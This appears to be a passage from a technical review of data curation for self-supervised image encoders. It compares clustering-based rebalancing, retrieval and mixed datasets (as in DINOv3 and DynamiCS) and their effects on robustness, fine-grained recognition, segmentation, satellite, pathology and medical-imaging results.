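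Vo and colleagues built a comparison set by retrieving 100 million neighbours of ImageNet's training images from their own pool, an average of about 78 per training image. They object that this method can miss a wide range of subjects because it finds only images that resemble the ones it starts from. Features trained on the retrieved set did best on ImageNet, but features trained on the clustered set did better on sketches, species and landmarks. Retrieval also can't make up for a shortage of images in the pool. If the pool has only ten guenon photographs, retrieving more neighbours of one brings in other monkeys.

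People still decide which concepts count when they choose the seeds. With clustering, the encoder determines which concepts count, and its influence is harder to see.

### The mixture behind DINOv3

For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues combined both methods with standard datasets. They began with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, which had already passed the platform's content moderation, and built three parts:

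- **Clustered images.** They computed DINOv2 embeddings and ran hierarchical k-means with five levels, from 200 million clusters at the bottom to 25,000 at the top. Balanced sampling then left 1.689 billion images, about a tenth of the pool.
- **Retrieved images.** They collected images from the same pool that resemble those in selected seed datasets.
- **Public datasets.** They added ImageNet, its larger version ImageNet-22k, and Mapillary's collection of street scenes.

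The mixture also depends on how often training samples each part. In 10% of training steps, the whole batch comes from ImageNet, and the other steps mix all the remaining parts. With batches of 4,096 images and a million steps, the first phase of training uses each ImageNet photograph about 320 times and each clustered web image about twice at most. ImageNet is less than a thousandth of the collection but a tenth of the training, so the model relies heavily on one hand-made list of 1,000 classes.

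Siméoni and colleagues overstate their case when they write that the clustered part guarantees balanced coverage of all visual concepts on the web. The images come from Instagram, where few people post scanned documents or spare parts, and the clusters can't separate concepts that DINOv2 fails to tell apart. Their reason for adding the other parts is more convincing. Clustering is meant to make the data diverse and balanced, while retrieval is meant to make it useful for common tasks. In a short comparison, the mixture beat each method alone on all five tests.

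### Drawing new samples in every epoch

These methods choose a subset once and train on it throughout. The method in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, which the paper calls DynamiCS, draws a new subset for each epoch, or pass through the data, and shows the images of small clusters more than once. If cluster i has c_i samples, the program draws

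S_i = T · c_i^α / Σ c_j^α

of them, where T is the total per epoch and α sets how much of the original imbalance remains. (This α is not the power-law exponent from earlier sections.) With α = 1, every sample has the same chance, and with α = 0, every cluster contributes equally. The researchers chose α = 0.2 and set T to half the dataset.

In the 1,000-concept example, with one cluster per concept and 500,000 draws per epoch, the top concept would go from 134,000 images to about 1,600 draws. The last concept would go from 134 images to about 400 draws, so each of its images would appear about three times per epoch. Concepts beyond roughly rank 250 would get more draws than they have images, and the rest would get fewer. The ratio between the first and last concepts would fall from 1,000 to 4, but the concepts would stay in the same order of frequency. After ten epochs, the model would have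 seen about 15,000 different images of the top concept, compared with 1,600 if the subset never changed.

The clusters come from k-means on DINOv2 embeddings, with 50,000 centres. Since k-means splits large concepts, the program then merges centres whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.7, which leaves 10,808 clusters. In a small test, merging produced most of the gain in ImageNet accuracy, which was 33.8% with random sampling, 34.9% with cluster sampling without merging, and 39.2% with merging. We would expect this from Zador's result, since plain k-means clusters in many dimensions give little information about how common a concept is.

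The same small test gives weaker evidence for the choice of α. Accuracy peaked at α = 0.2, which fits the paper's claim that the best distribution keeps some of the original imbalance. But α = 0 was only 0.7 points lower, both on ImageNet and on "Let It Wag!", the test of rare concepts. Any value from 0 to 0.8 beat random sampling.

A larger experiment, with a CLIP model trained on 130 million filtered pairs from DataComp, separated the effect of cluster sampling from that of fresh draws.

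| Sampling | ImageNet | "Let It Wag!" |
|---|---|---|
| Random half, fixed | 64.5% | 35.5% |
| Random half, new each epoch | 66.2% | 36.2% |
| By cluster, fixed | 68.0% | 43.7% |
| By cluster, new each epoch | 69.2% | 46.5% |

Cluster sampling accounted for most of the gain, and it helped rare concepts two to three times as much as it raised the ImageNet average. Fresh draws made a smaller difference, but they helped rare concepts more when combined with cluster sampling. This makes sense because a fixed selection repeats the same few images from small clusters and the same subset of images from large ones.

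To check whether rebalancing hurt performance on frequent classes, the researchers sorted the ImageNet classes by their frequency in LAION-400M captions and divided them into 25 groups of 40. At equal training length, DynamiCS performed better than random sampling in every group. Compared with a model trained on twice as many samples without rebalancing, it was better on rare classes and only slightly worse on frequent ones.

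Few ImageNet classes are common on the web, however, so the drawbacks of rebalancing appear on other benchmarks. In the DataComp experiment, switching from a fixed random half to DynamiCS raised accuracy on bird species from 50.7% to 65.2% but lowered it on car models from 83.7% to 74.7%. MetaCLIP's cap also raised accuracy on birds and lowered it on cars. Cars are common on the web, but any single model year may be rare, so thinning out a large cluster of cars also discards many of the few pictures that distinguish one model from the next.

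## What rebalancing does to transfer and robustness

Reducing the share of common subjects in the training data improves CLIP on birds but can make it worse on cars. Image encoders trained without captions show a similar trade-off. Rebalancing helps them most with unusual images and fine distinctions, but it can hurt performance on tasks that depend on the subjects it makes less common.

### Raw and rebalanced web images

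Vo and colleagues pretrained the same network on their pool of 743 million web images and on 100 million images that hierarchical clustering selected from it. The pool no longer contained near-duplicates or copies of test images, so neither set has an advantage from them. They used the DINOv2 method to train ViT-L, a vision transformer with about 300 million parameters, and later ViT-g, which has about 1.1 billion. They tested each network's features with linear probes.

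The ImageNet classifier learns from ImageNet's training photographs and then labels new pictures of the same classes. Each test set changes something different:

- **ImageNet validation** has photographs of the same kind as the training set.
- **ImageNet-A** has natural photographs that a ResNet-50 network misclassifies.
- **ImageNet-Sketch** has black-and-white sketches.
- **ImageNet-R** has art and other renditions of 200 classes.
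- **ObjectNet** has objects in random positions, against random backgrounds and from unusual angles.

On iNaturalist, a new classifier learns to identify species, so the test measures whether the features transfer to fine distinctions between classes with uneven numbers of examples. The landmark tests use no classifier. They rank pictures by similarity to a photograph of a building, and the score is high if other pictures of that building rank highest.

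| Test | ViT-L, raw | ViT-L, rebalanced | ViT-g, raw | ViT-g, rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.8 | 84.7 | 85.0 | 85.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 46.9 | 66.4 | 65.8 | 75.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 54.0 | 60.5 | 59.9 | 64.1 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 65.9 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 80.6 |
| iNaturalist 2021 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 79.6 | 85.5 |
| Oxford landmarks | 14.3 | 32.1 | 35.8 | 33.2 |

Rebalancing raises ViT-L's accuracy by 1.9 points on ImageNet and 19.5 on ImageNet-A. The gains differ partly because a model that starts at 82.8% on ImageNet has less room to improve. As a share of errors, rebalancing removed 11% on ImageNet, 14% on sketches, 29% on iNaturalist 2018 and 37% on ImageNet-A. By this measure, the gain on sketches is barely larger than on ImageNet, but the gains on iNaturalist and ImageNet-A are still much larger.

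The standard test probably hides weak features because the classifier has about 1,300 labelled photographs per class. It can combine many faint signals, including an object's usual background. These signals still work on new photographs of the same kind but fail when the background or style changes. For example, Vo and colleagues computed embeddings for clustering with a ViT-L pretrained on ImageNet alone. It scored 83.0% on ImageNet, about the same as the network pretrained on raw web images, but its 34.7% on sketches was 19 points below that network's score.

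The comparison lacks a random sample of 100 million images, which would show the effect of the smaller size alone. The closest substitute is a 100-million-image subset selected using k-means with random starting centres, which balanced the data poorly. A ViT-L pretrained on this subset scored 47.7% on ImageNet-A and 53.9% on sketches, nearly the same as one pretrained on the raw pool. Using fewer images therefore doesn't seem to explain the gains.

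### Larger models gain less

With ViT-g, the gain on ImageNet-A is 9.6 points, half the gain with ViT-L. The share of errors removed falls less, from 37% to 28%. The gains on iNaturalist 2018 are similar for both networks, but on Oxford landmarks ViT-L gains while ViT-g loses 2.6 points.

ViT-g pretrained on raw images does about as well on ImageNet-A and sketches as ViT-L pretrained on rebalanced ones, so nearly quadrupling the parameters had about the same effect on these tests as rebalancing. This fits the earlier finding that a network with limited capacity uses it on frequent concepts first, because a larger network has more left for rare ones. On iNaturalist 2018, the larger network on raw data was still 3.5 points behind the smaller one on rebalanced data. Two sizes are too few to predict whether the gains from rebalancing would disappear in a much larger model.

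### What rebalancing costs

Raw data was slightly better for tasks that need a prediction for every part of an image. In segmentation, the model labels each pixel, and the score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions. With ViT-g, the raw pool led by 50.0 to 48.9 on ADE20K, 83.7 to 82.8 on Pascal VOC and 70.1 to 69.5 on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. Its depth estimates also had lower errors, by 7% on NYU, a set of indoor scenes, and by 3% on SUN RGB-D.

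Vo and colleagues attribute this to the loss of indoor pictures, because rebalancing removed most of the bedrooms, interiors and buildings in the pool's largest clusters. This explanation fits the depth results, since the error on KITTI, which shows roads, hardly changed. It fits the loss on Cityscapes less well. The raw pool also has seven times as many distinct images, which may help with pixel-level detail.

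Rebalancing improved accuracy only slightly for poorer households in Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday objects from 289 households in 54 countries. With ViT-g, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 66.7% for low-income households and hardly changed for the others. The gap between Europe and Africa narrowed by 1.2 points, but two thirds of that came from lower accuracy in Europe. Vo and colleagues suspect that the pool itself has too little variety, and rebalancing can't add images that the pool lacks.

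A more serious problem, described in the previous section, is that clustering with embeddings from the raw pool gave worse features than no curation at all. The table shows how much a ViT-L's accuracy depends on the embeddings used for clustering.

| Data behind the clustering embeddings | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Sketch | iNaturalist 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clustering (raw pool) | 82.8 | 46.9 | 54.0 | 65.9 |
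| Raw pool | 82.2 | 39.6 | 51.7 | 63.0 |
| ImageNet | 84.7 | 66.4 | 60.5 | 75.7 |
| ImageNet-22k | 84.9 | 69.1 | 61.7 | 76.5 |

ImageNet-22k, a larger hand-labelled collection that includes ImageNet's classes, gave the best results. The method needs no labels, but the network learned what counts as similar from a hand-picked set of photographs. Since ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch also use ImageNet's classes, some of the gain may come from ImageNet's choice of subjects. Given the iNaturalist results, this probably doesn't explain all of the gain, although ImageNet has many animals too.

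### Clustering, retrieval and the DINOv3 mixture

Retrieval collects web images similar to those in chosen datasets. Vo and colleagues found that a ViT-g trained on images retrieved to match ImageNet scored 86.1% on ImageNet, higher than one trained on a set balanced by clustering. On ObjectNet it scored 65.1%, compared with 67.1% for the raw pool and 69.3% for clustering. It was also about ten points worse than the raw pool at finding Paris landmarks.

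Siméoni and colleagues made the same comparison for DINOv3 on their Instagram pool, training one model on each dataset for 200,000 steps, a fifth of the normal first phase. The table repeats the raw and clustering scores from an earlier section and adds those for retrieval and the mixture.

| Test | Raw | Clustering | Retrieval | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, nearest neighbours | 80.1 | 79.4 | 84.0 | 84.6 |
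| ImageNet, linear | 84.8 | 85.4 | 86.7 | 87.2 |
| ObjectNet | 70.3 | 72.3 | 70.7 | 72.8 |
| iNaturalist 2021 | 70.1 | 81.3 | 86.0 | 87.0 |
| Paris landmarks | 63.3 | 85.2 | 82.7 | 85.9 |

Retrieval did better than clustering on ImageNet and species but worse on ObjectNet and landmarks. This suggests that retrieval mainly improves results on tests that resemble the datasets it starts from.

The mixture also includes ImageNet itself. It beats clustering by 5.2 points with nearest neighbours on ImageNet and by 0.5 points on ObjectNet, so much of the gain on ImageNet probably comes from training on ImageNet. The comparison also uses short training runs. The gap between raw and curated data might change over a full run, which would give the model more time to learn rare concepts.

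Yang and colleagues argue that this kind of curation, which collects images around benchmark datasets, produces good scores now but may leave a model fragile on different data later. Their alternative first trains a model to reconstruct hidden patches of raw images, then uses its error on each image as the probability of keeping that image, so an image with a loss of 0.3 has a 30% chance of being kept. This reduces the number of easily reconstructed images without needing a list of subjects.

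### Satellite images

Vo and colleagues also rebalanced 18 million satellite images, keeping 9 million, and used the pretrained networks to estimate tree height. Rebalancing raised their main measure, R² (the share of the variation in height that the estimates explain), from 0.51 to 0.61 on average over four test sets. The largest gain, from 0.34 to 0.53, came on images taken from aircraft, which differ most from the training data. The average error barely changed, from 3.0 to 2.9 metres.

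The clustering embeddings here came from a network trained on the raw satellite pool. Doing the same with web images ruined the result. The satellite pool may have avoided this because Vo and colleagues had sampled it mainly from areas with vegetation, and it had no websites or product photos to dominate it.

The benefit was much smaller in a more recent study. *Less Is More* (Astruc, Gonthier and colleagues, 2026) used several methods to select 1% of an archive of 2.2 million satellite images. It pretrained a masked autoencoder from scratch on each selection, with the same number of training steps, and tested it on ten tasks. Pretraining on the full archive gave average scores of 62.9 in classification and 50.2 in segmentation, and the table shows the differences from those scores.

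| How they chose the 1% | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the globe | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| Hierarchical k-means | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Equal shares for land-cover classes | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Equal shares for climate zones | +1.0 | +1.6 |
| Removing images with similar embeddings (SemDeDup) | +0.9 | +1.5 |
| Most built-up areas | −0.5 | +2.0 |
| GeoSelect, their own method | +2.4 | +2.2 |

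Hierarchical k-means did better than an even sample of the globe, so balancing subjects helped at a fixed dataset size. But simple rules based on land cover or climate did at least as well. Astruc and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences, because they could do only a few independent runs.

GeoSelect selects for variety both across images and within each one. It favours images whose patches differ, so it keeps few pictures of unbroken ice or rainforest. When Astruc and colleagues ranked the images in each cluster by internal variety alone, they gained 2.0 and 2.3 points, nearly the same as with the full method. A masked autoencoder learns little from an image of unbroken forest, because it can fill in the hidden patches from their neighbours. Counting concepts doesn't measure this internal variety, which mattered more here than balance and which Yang and colleagues'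 sampling by reconstruction error may also capture.

### Tissue slides

Balancing a pathology dataset had no effect until Chen, Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues (2025) also balanced the batches. In *Revisiting Automatic Data Curation for Vision Foundation Models in Digital Pathology*, they cut about 37,000 microscope slides into 350 million small tiles, clustered the tiles hierarchically, and trained a ViT-L with DINOv2 on a 10% sample. They tested the model on labelled image regions and on whole slides.

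| Training data | Batches | Image regions | Whole slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tiles | Random | 79.9 | 82.6 |
| Rebalanced 10% | Random | 79.8 | 81.5 |
| Rebalanced 10% | Equal numbers from each cluster | 82.0 | 83.3 |

The rebalanced 10% was still uneven because two large groups held about two thirds of the original tiles, and the small clusters ran out long before the sample was complete. Drawing equal numbers from each of the 62 top clusters for every batch balanced the batches, but it repeated tiles from small clusters more often. This agrees with the earlier evidence that DINO-like methods are sensitive to what a batch contains.

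Chen and colleagues report no run with all 350 million tiles and balanced batches, so the gain might come entirely from the batches, and discarding tiles might be unnecessary. Their result also counts against the idea that rebalancing works by adding relevant images, because the benchmarks mostly cover breast, colon and lung tissue, whose share fell from 17% of all tiles to 10.5% of the rebalanced set.

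### Similar images and varied images

Rebalancing changes more than concept frequencies, so other properties of the data could explain the gains in robustness. For example, the gains could come from training images that closely resemble the test images.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP's robustness comes mainly from training images that closely resemble the test images. They measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each test image and its nearest neighbour in LAION. CLIP classified 35% of the test sketches correctly when LAION had nothing similar and up to 69% when it contained a duplicate. They then removed every LAION image that was closer to a test image than any ImageNet training image is, and retrained CLIP. Accuracy dropped only slightly, so highly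 similar images can't be the main source of CLIP's robustness.

This explanation is even weaker for the gains from rebalancing. Every image in the rebalanced set of Vo and colleagues also belongs to the raw pool, so for any test image, the raw pool's nearest neighbour is at least as close. Rebalancing can still change how often the model trains on that neighbour. If sketches are rare on the web, rebalancing makes them a larger share of training, which could improve results on sketches even if the model recognises rare objects no better. A second experiment by Mayilvahanan and colleagues shows that similarity to the test data matters. CLIP trained on the 100 million LAION images most similar to six ImageNet-based test sets did about as well as CLIP trained on twice as many, while removing images at random reduced performance more.

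Variety is another candidate. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, asked why CLIP loses less accuracy under shift than ordinary ImageNet models. Models that do better on ImageNet usually also do better on shifted tests. To separate the two, they use effective robustness:

ρ = (accuracy on the shifted test) − β(accuracy on ImageNet),

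where β is a curve fitted to ordinary ImageNet models. A model with ρ = 0 is as accurate on the shifted test as its ImageNet score predicts.

Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness. They created ImageNet-Captions, which Wen and colleagues later used, and trained CLIP on its images and text and a standard classifier on the same images and their labels. CLIP was no more robust than the classifier, so learning from language wasn't the cause. They also pretrained SimCLR on the images of YFCC-15M, then matched the captions to class names by word search. The resulting model did about as well as CLIP. Earlier work had shown that randomly removing training data lowers accuracy but doesn't change effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that the main cause is CLIP's more diverse training distribution.

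Their experiments show that the source of the images matters, but they don't isolate the effect of balance because the datasets also differ in style and subject. Still, models trained on YFCC, which is unbalanced, are more robust than models trained on ImageNet, which is balanced. Vo and colleagues found a similar pattern. ViT-g scored 24.7% on sketches after pretraining on ImageNet and 59.9% after pretraining on the raw pool, a gain of 35.2 points, compared with the 4.2 points that rebalancing added. Variety matters more than balance, at least when the balanced dataset is small.

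A wider range of images can't explain the gains from rebalancing, since the raw pool contains everything in the rebalanced set. Rebalancing can only make the model train more evenly on the variety already there. This is hard to distinguish from balance between concepts, unless the concepts include styles, viewpoints and backgrounds. Vo and colleagues did find some clusters of this kind, for motorbikes by the sea, front and back views, and dark and light scenes. Balancing such clusters may improve results on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A even for common objects.

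Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, reach a different conclusion about variety. They pretrained models on different datasets, fine-tuned them and tested them mainly on wildlife-camera images. Robustness depended mainly on the amount of pretraining data, and it didn't change when they used a quarter of ImageNet's classes with four times as many images per class. Fine-tuning may explain some of the disagreement, because it lets a model learn what frozen features lack. The experiment varied the number of classes but kept the total number of images fixed, so it didn't test the effect of imbalance between classes.

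### Duplicates and poor images

Clustering also reduces the number of repeated and useless images. Vo and colleagues removed near-duplicates before comparing the two sets, so duplication doesn't explain the difference. But their pool still had hundreds of clusters of websites, and reducing those might help even if it did nothing for rare objects.

*IronViT* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separated some of these steps by training the same network for 100,000 iterations after each stage of cleaning. ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected version of ImageNet's test set.

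| Data | Images | ImageNet-V2 | Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 85 million | 77.4 | 63.6 | 73.4 | 87.0 | 52.1 |
| Broken images and near-copies removed | 79 million | 77.3 | 63.6 | 73.5 | 86.9 | 52.2 |
| Images with similar content removed | 64 million | 77.9 | 63.6 | 74.6 | 87.5 | 53.2 |
| Balanced by hierarchical clustering | 40 million | 78.1 | 63.9 | 73.5 | 88.0 | 53.5 |

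Removing near-copies had no measurable effect. Removing images with similar content helped more than balancing did on every test except sketches. Balancing lowered the score by a point on ImageNet-A, the test where Vo and colleagues saw their largest gain. However, removing similar content also partly balances the data, because it takes the most images from crowded clusters.

These gains are small because Huang and colleagues trained their network to imitate three pretrained models, including DINOv3. Those models already represent many rare concepts, and their outputs for every image carry information about them, so the mix of images should matter less than in ordinary self-supervised training. The gains are therefore limited evidence of how much rebalancing helps in that setting.

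The choice of images within a cluster can matter as much as the balance between clusters. Vo and colleagues filled the same cluster quotas in three ways. ViT-L reached 66.4% on ImageNet-A with random images, 64.3% with those nearest the cluster centres and 54.3% with those farthest away. On sketches, the farthest images gave 53.5%, slightly below the raw pool, so equal quotas alone don't produce the gain. Vo and colleagues think that images at the edge of a cluster don't spread evenly over the data. These images may also be odd or of poor quality.

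A cleaner test would remove similar and low-quality images first, then compare a balanced sample with a random one of the same size. The satellite study comes closest to this, since it includes a geographically even sample of the same size and a version that removes copies before clustering. In that study, balancing scored a point or two higher than the geographic sample, and removing copies first added 0.3 points in classification and nothing in segmentation.

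### When the intended use is skewed

Most of these tests have similar numbers of images per class, which favours models trained on balanced data. People rarely use a model so evenly. For example, a shop's image search gets many more pictures of shoes than of monkeys.

The log-linear relation that Udandarao and colleagues found for CLIP gives a rough idea of the best mix. Suppose that accuracy on concept k is a + b·log₁₀(f_k), where f_k is its number of training images, and that a share w_k of the model's use concerns that concept. The average accuracy in use is then

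a + b · Σ w_k · log₁₀(f_k).

The benefit of an extra image of concept k is proportional to w_k/f_k, where w_k is the concept's share of use and f_k is its number of training images. With a fixed total of F images, the best allocation makes this ratio equal for all concepts, which gives f_k = w_k·F. Each concept's share of the training images should therefore match its share of use. Equal numbers are best only if people use the model equally often for every concept.

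The table applies this to the 1,000-concept example, with a million images, α = 1 and b = 6. It shows how many points of average accuracy each mix loses compared with the best mix.

| Training mix | Use follows web proportions | Use spread evenly over concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Web proportions | 0 | 2.7 |
| Equal numbers | 4.5 | 0 |
| Half of each | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The calculation assumes that each concept has enough distinct images and that the model learns each concept only from that concept's images. Earlier sections gave reasons to doubt both assumptions. A model that learns about guenons from other animals loses less on the tail than the formula predicts. The calculation still shows why fully balancing the data can hurt performance in ordinary use.

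Medical scans provide some evidence for matching training data to its intended use. In *Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining*, Patsatzi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) chose 4,500 abdominal CT scans with their reports from a pool of 35,000 from two institutions, ranking scans by similarity to a reference set of 5,000 good examples. Pretraining on the chosen scans gave an F1 score of 0.742 on 30 common findings, compared with 0.648 for random selection and 0.605 for k-means clustering. The reference set and this test came from the same institution, which favours the method, but it also led on scans from the other institution, with 0.710 against 0.682 for random selection and 0.652 for clustering.

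Patsatzi and colleagues then rebalanced the reference set so that rare diseases were better represented. Performance dropped by 10% to 14%, and the average for the ten rarest findings dropped by 8% to 10%. They hypothesize that the balance in the reference set didn't carry over to the scans retrieved with it. If so, the result is a warning about the method more than evidence that rare findings don't need extra data.

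Skewed satellite data can also work well. Astruc and colleagues repeated their comparison using DINOv2 and 10% of the archive. Training on only the most built-up areas gave a classification score of 67.3, compared with 63.8 for the full archive and 67.6 for GeoSelect. Cities cover a tiny part of the Earth's surface, so this sample is highly unbalanced. But city images are full of detail, and many of the tasks concern places where people live or farm.

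A developer who knows what a model will be used for can balance its training data within that domain. *Sapiens2* (2026), which presents a model for images of people, describes filtering about 4 billion web images down to roughly 1 billion that show a person clearly, then balancing those across poses, viewpoints, clothing, scenes and lighting. The target distribution is uniform over the ways people appear and gives almost no weight to other subjects.

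A general-purpose encoder has no such fixed use, and this case worries Yang and colleagues. The half-and-half option in the table looks like a safe choice here, since it loses less than a point however people use the model.
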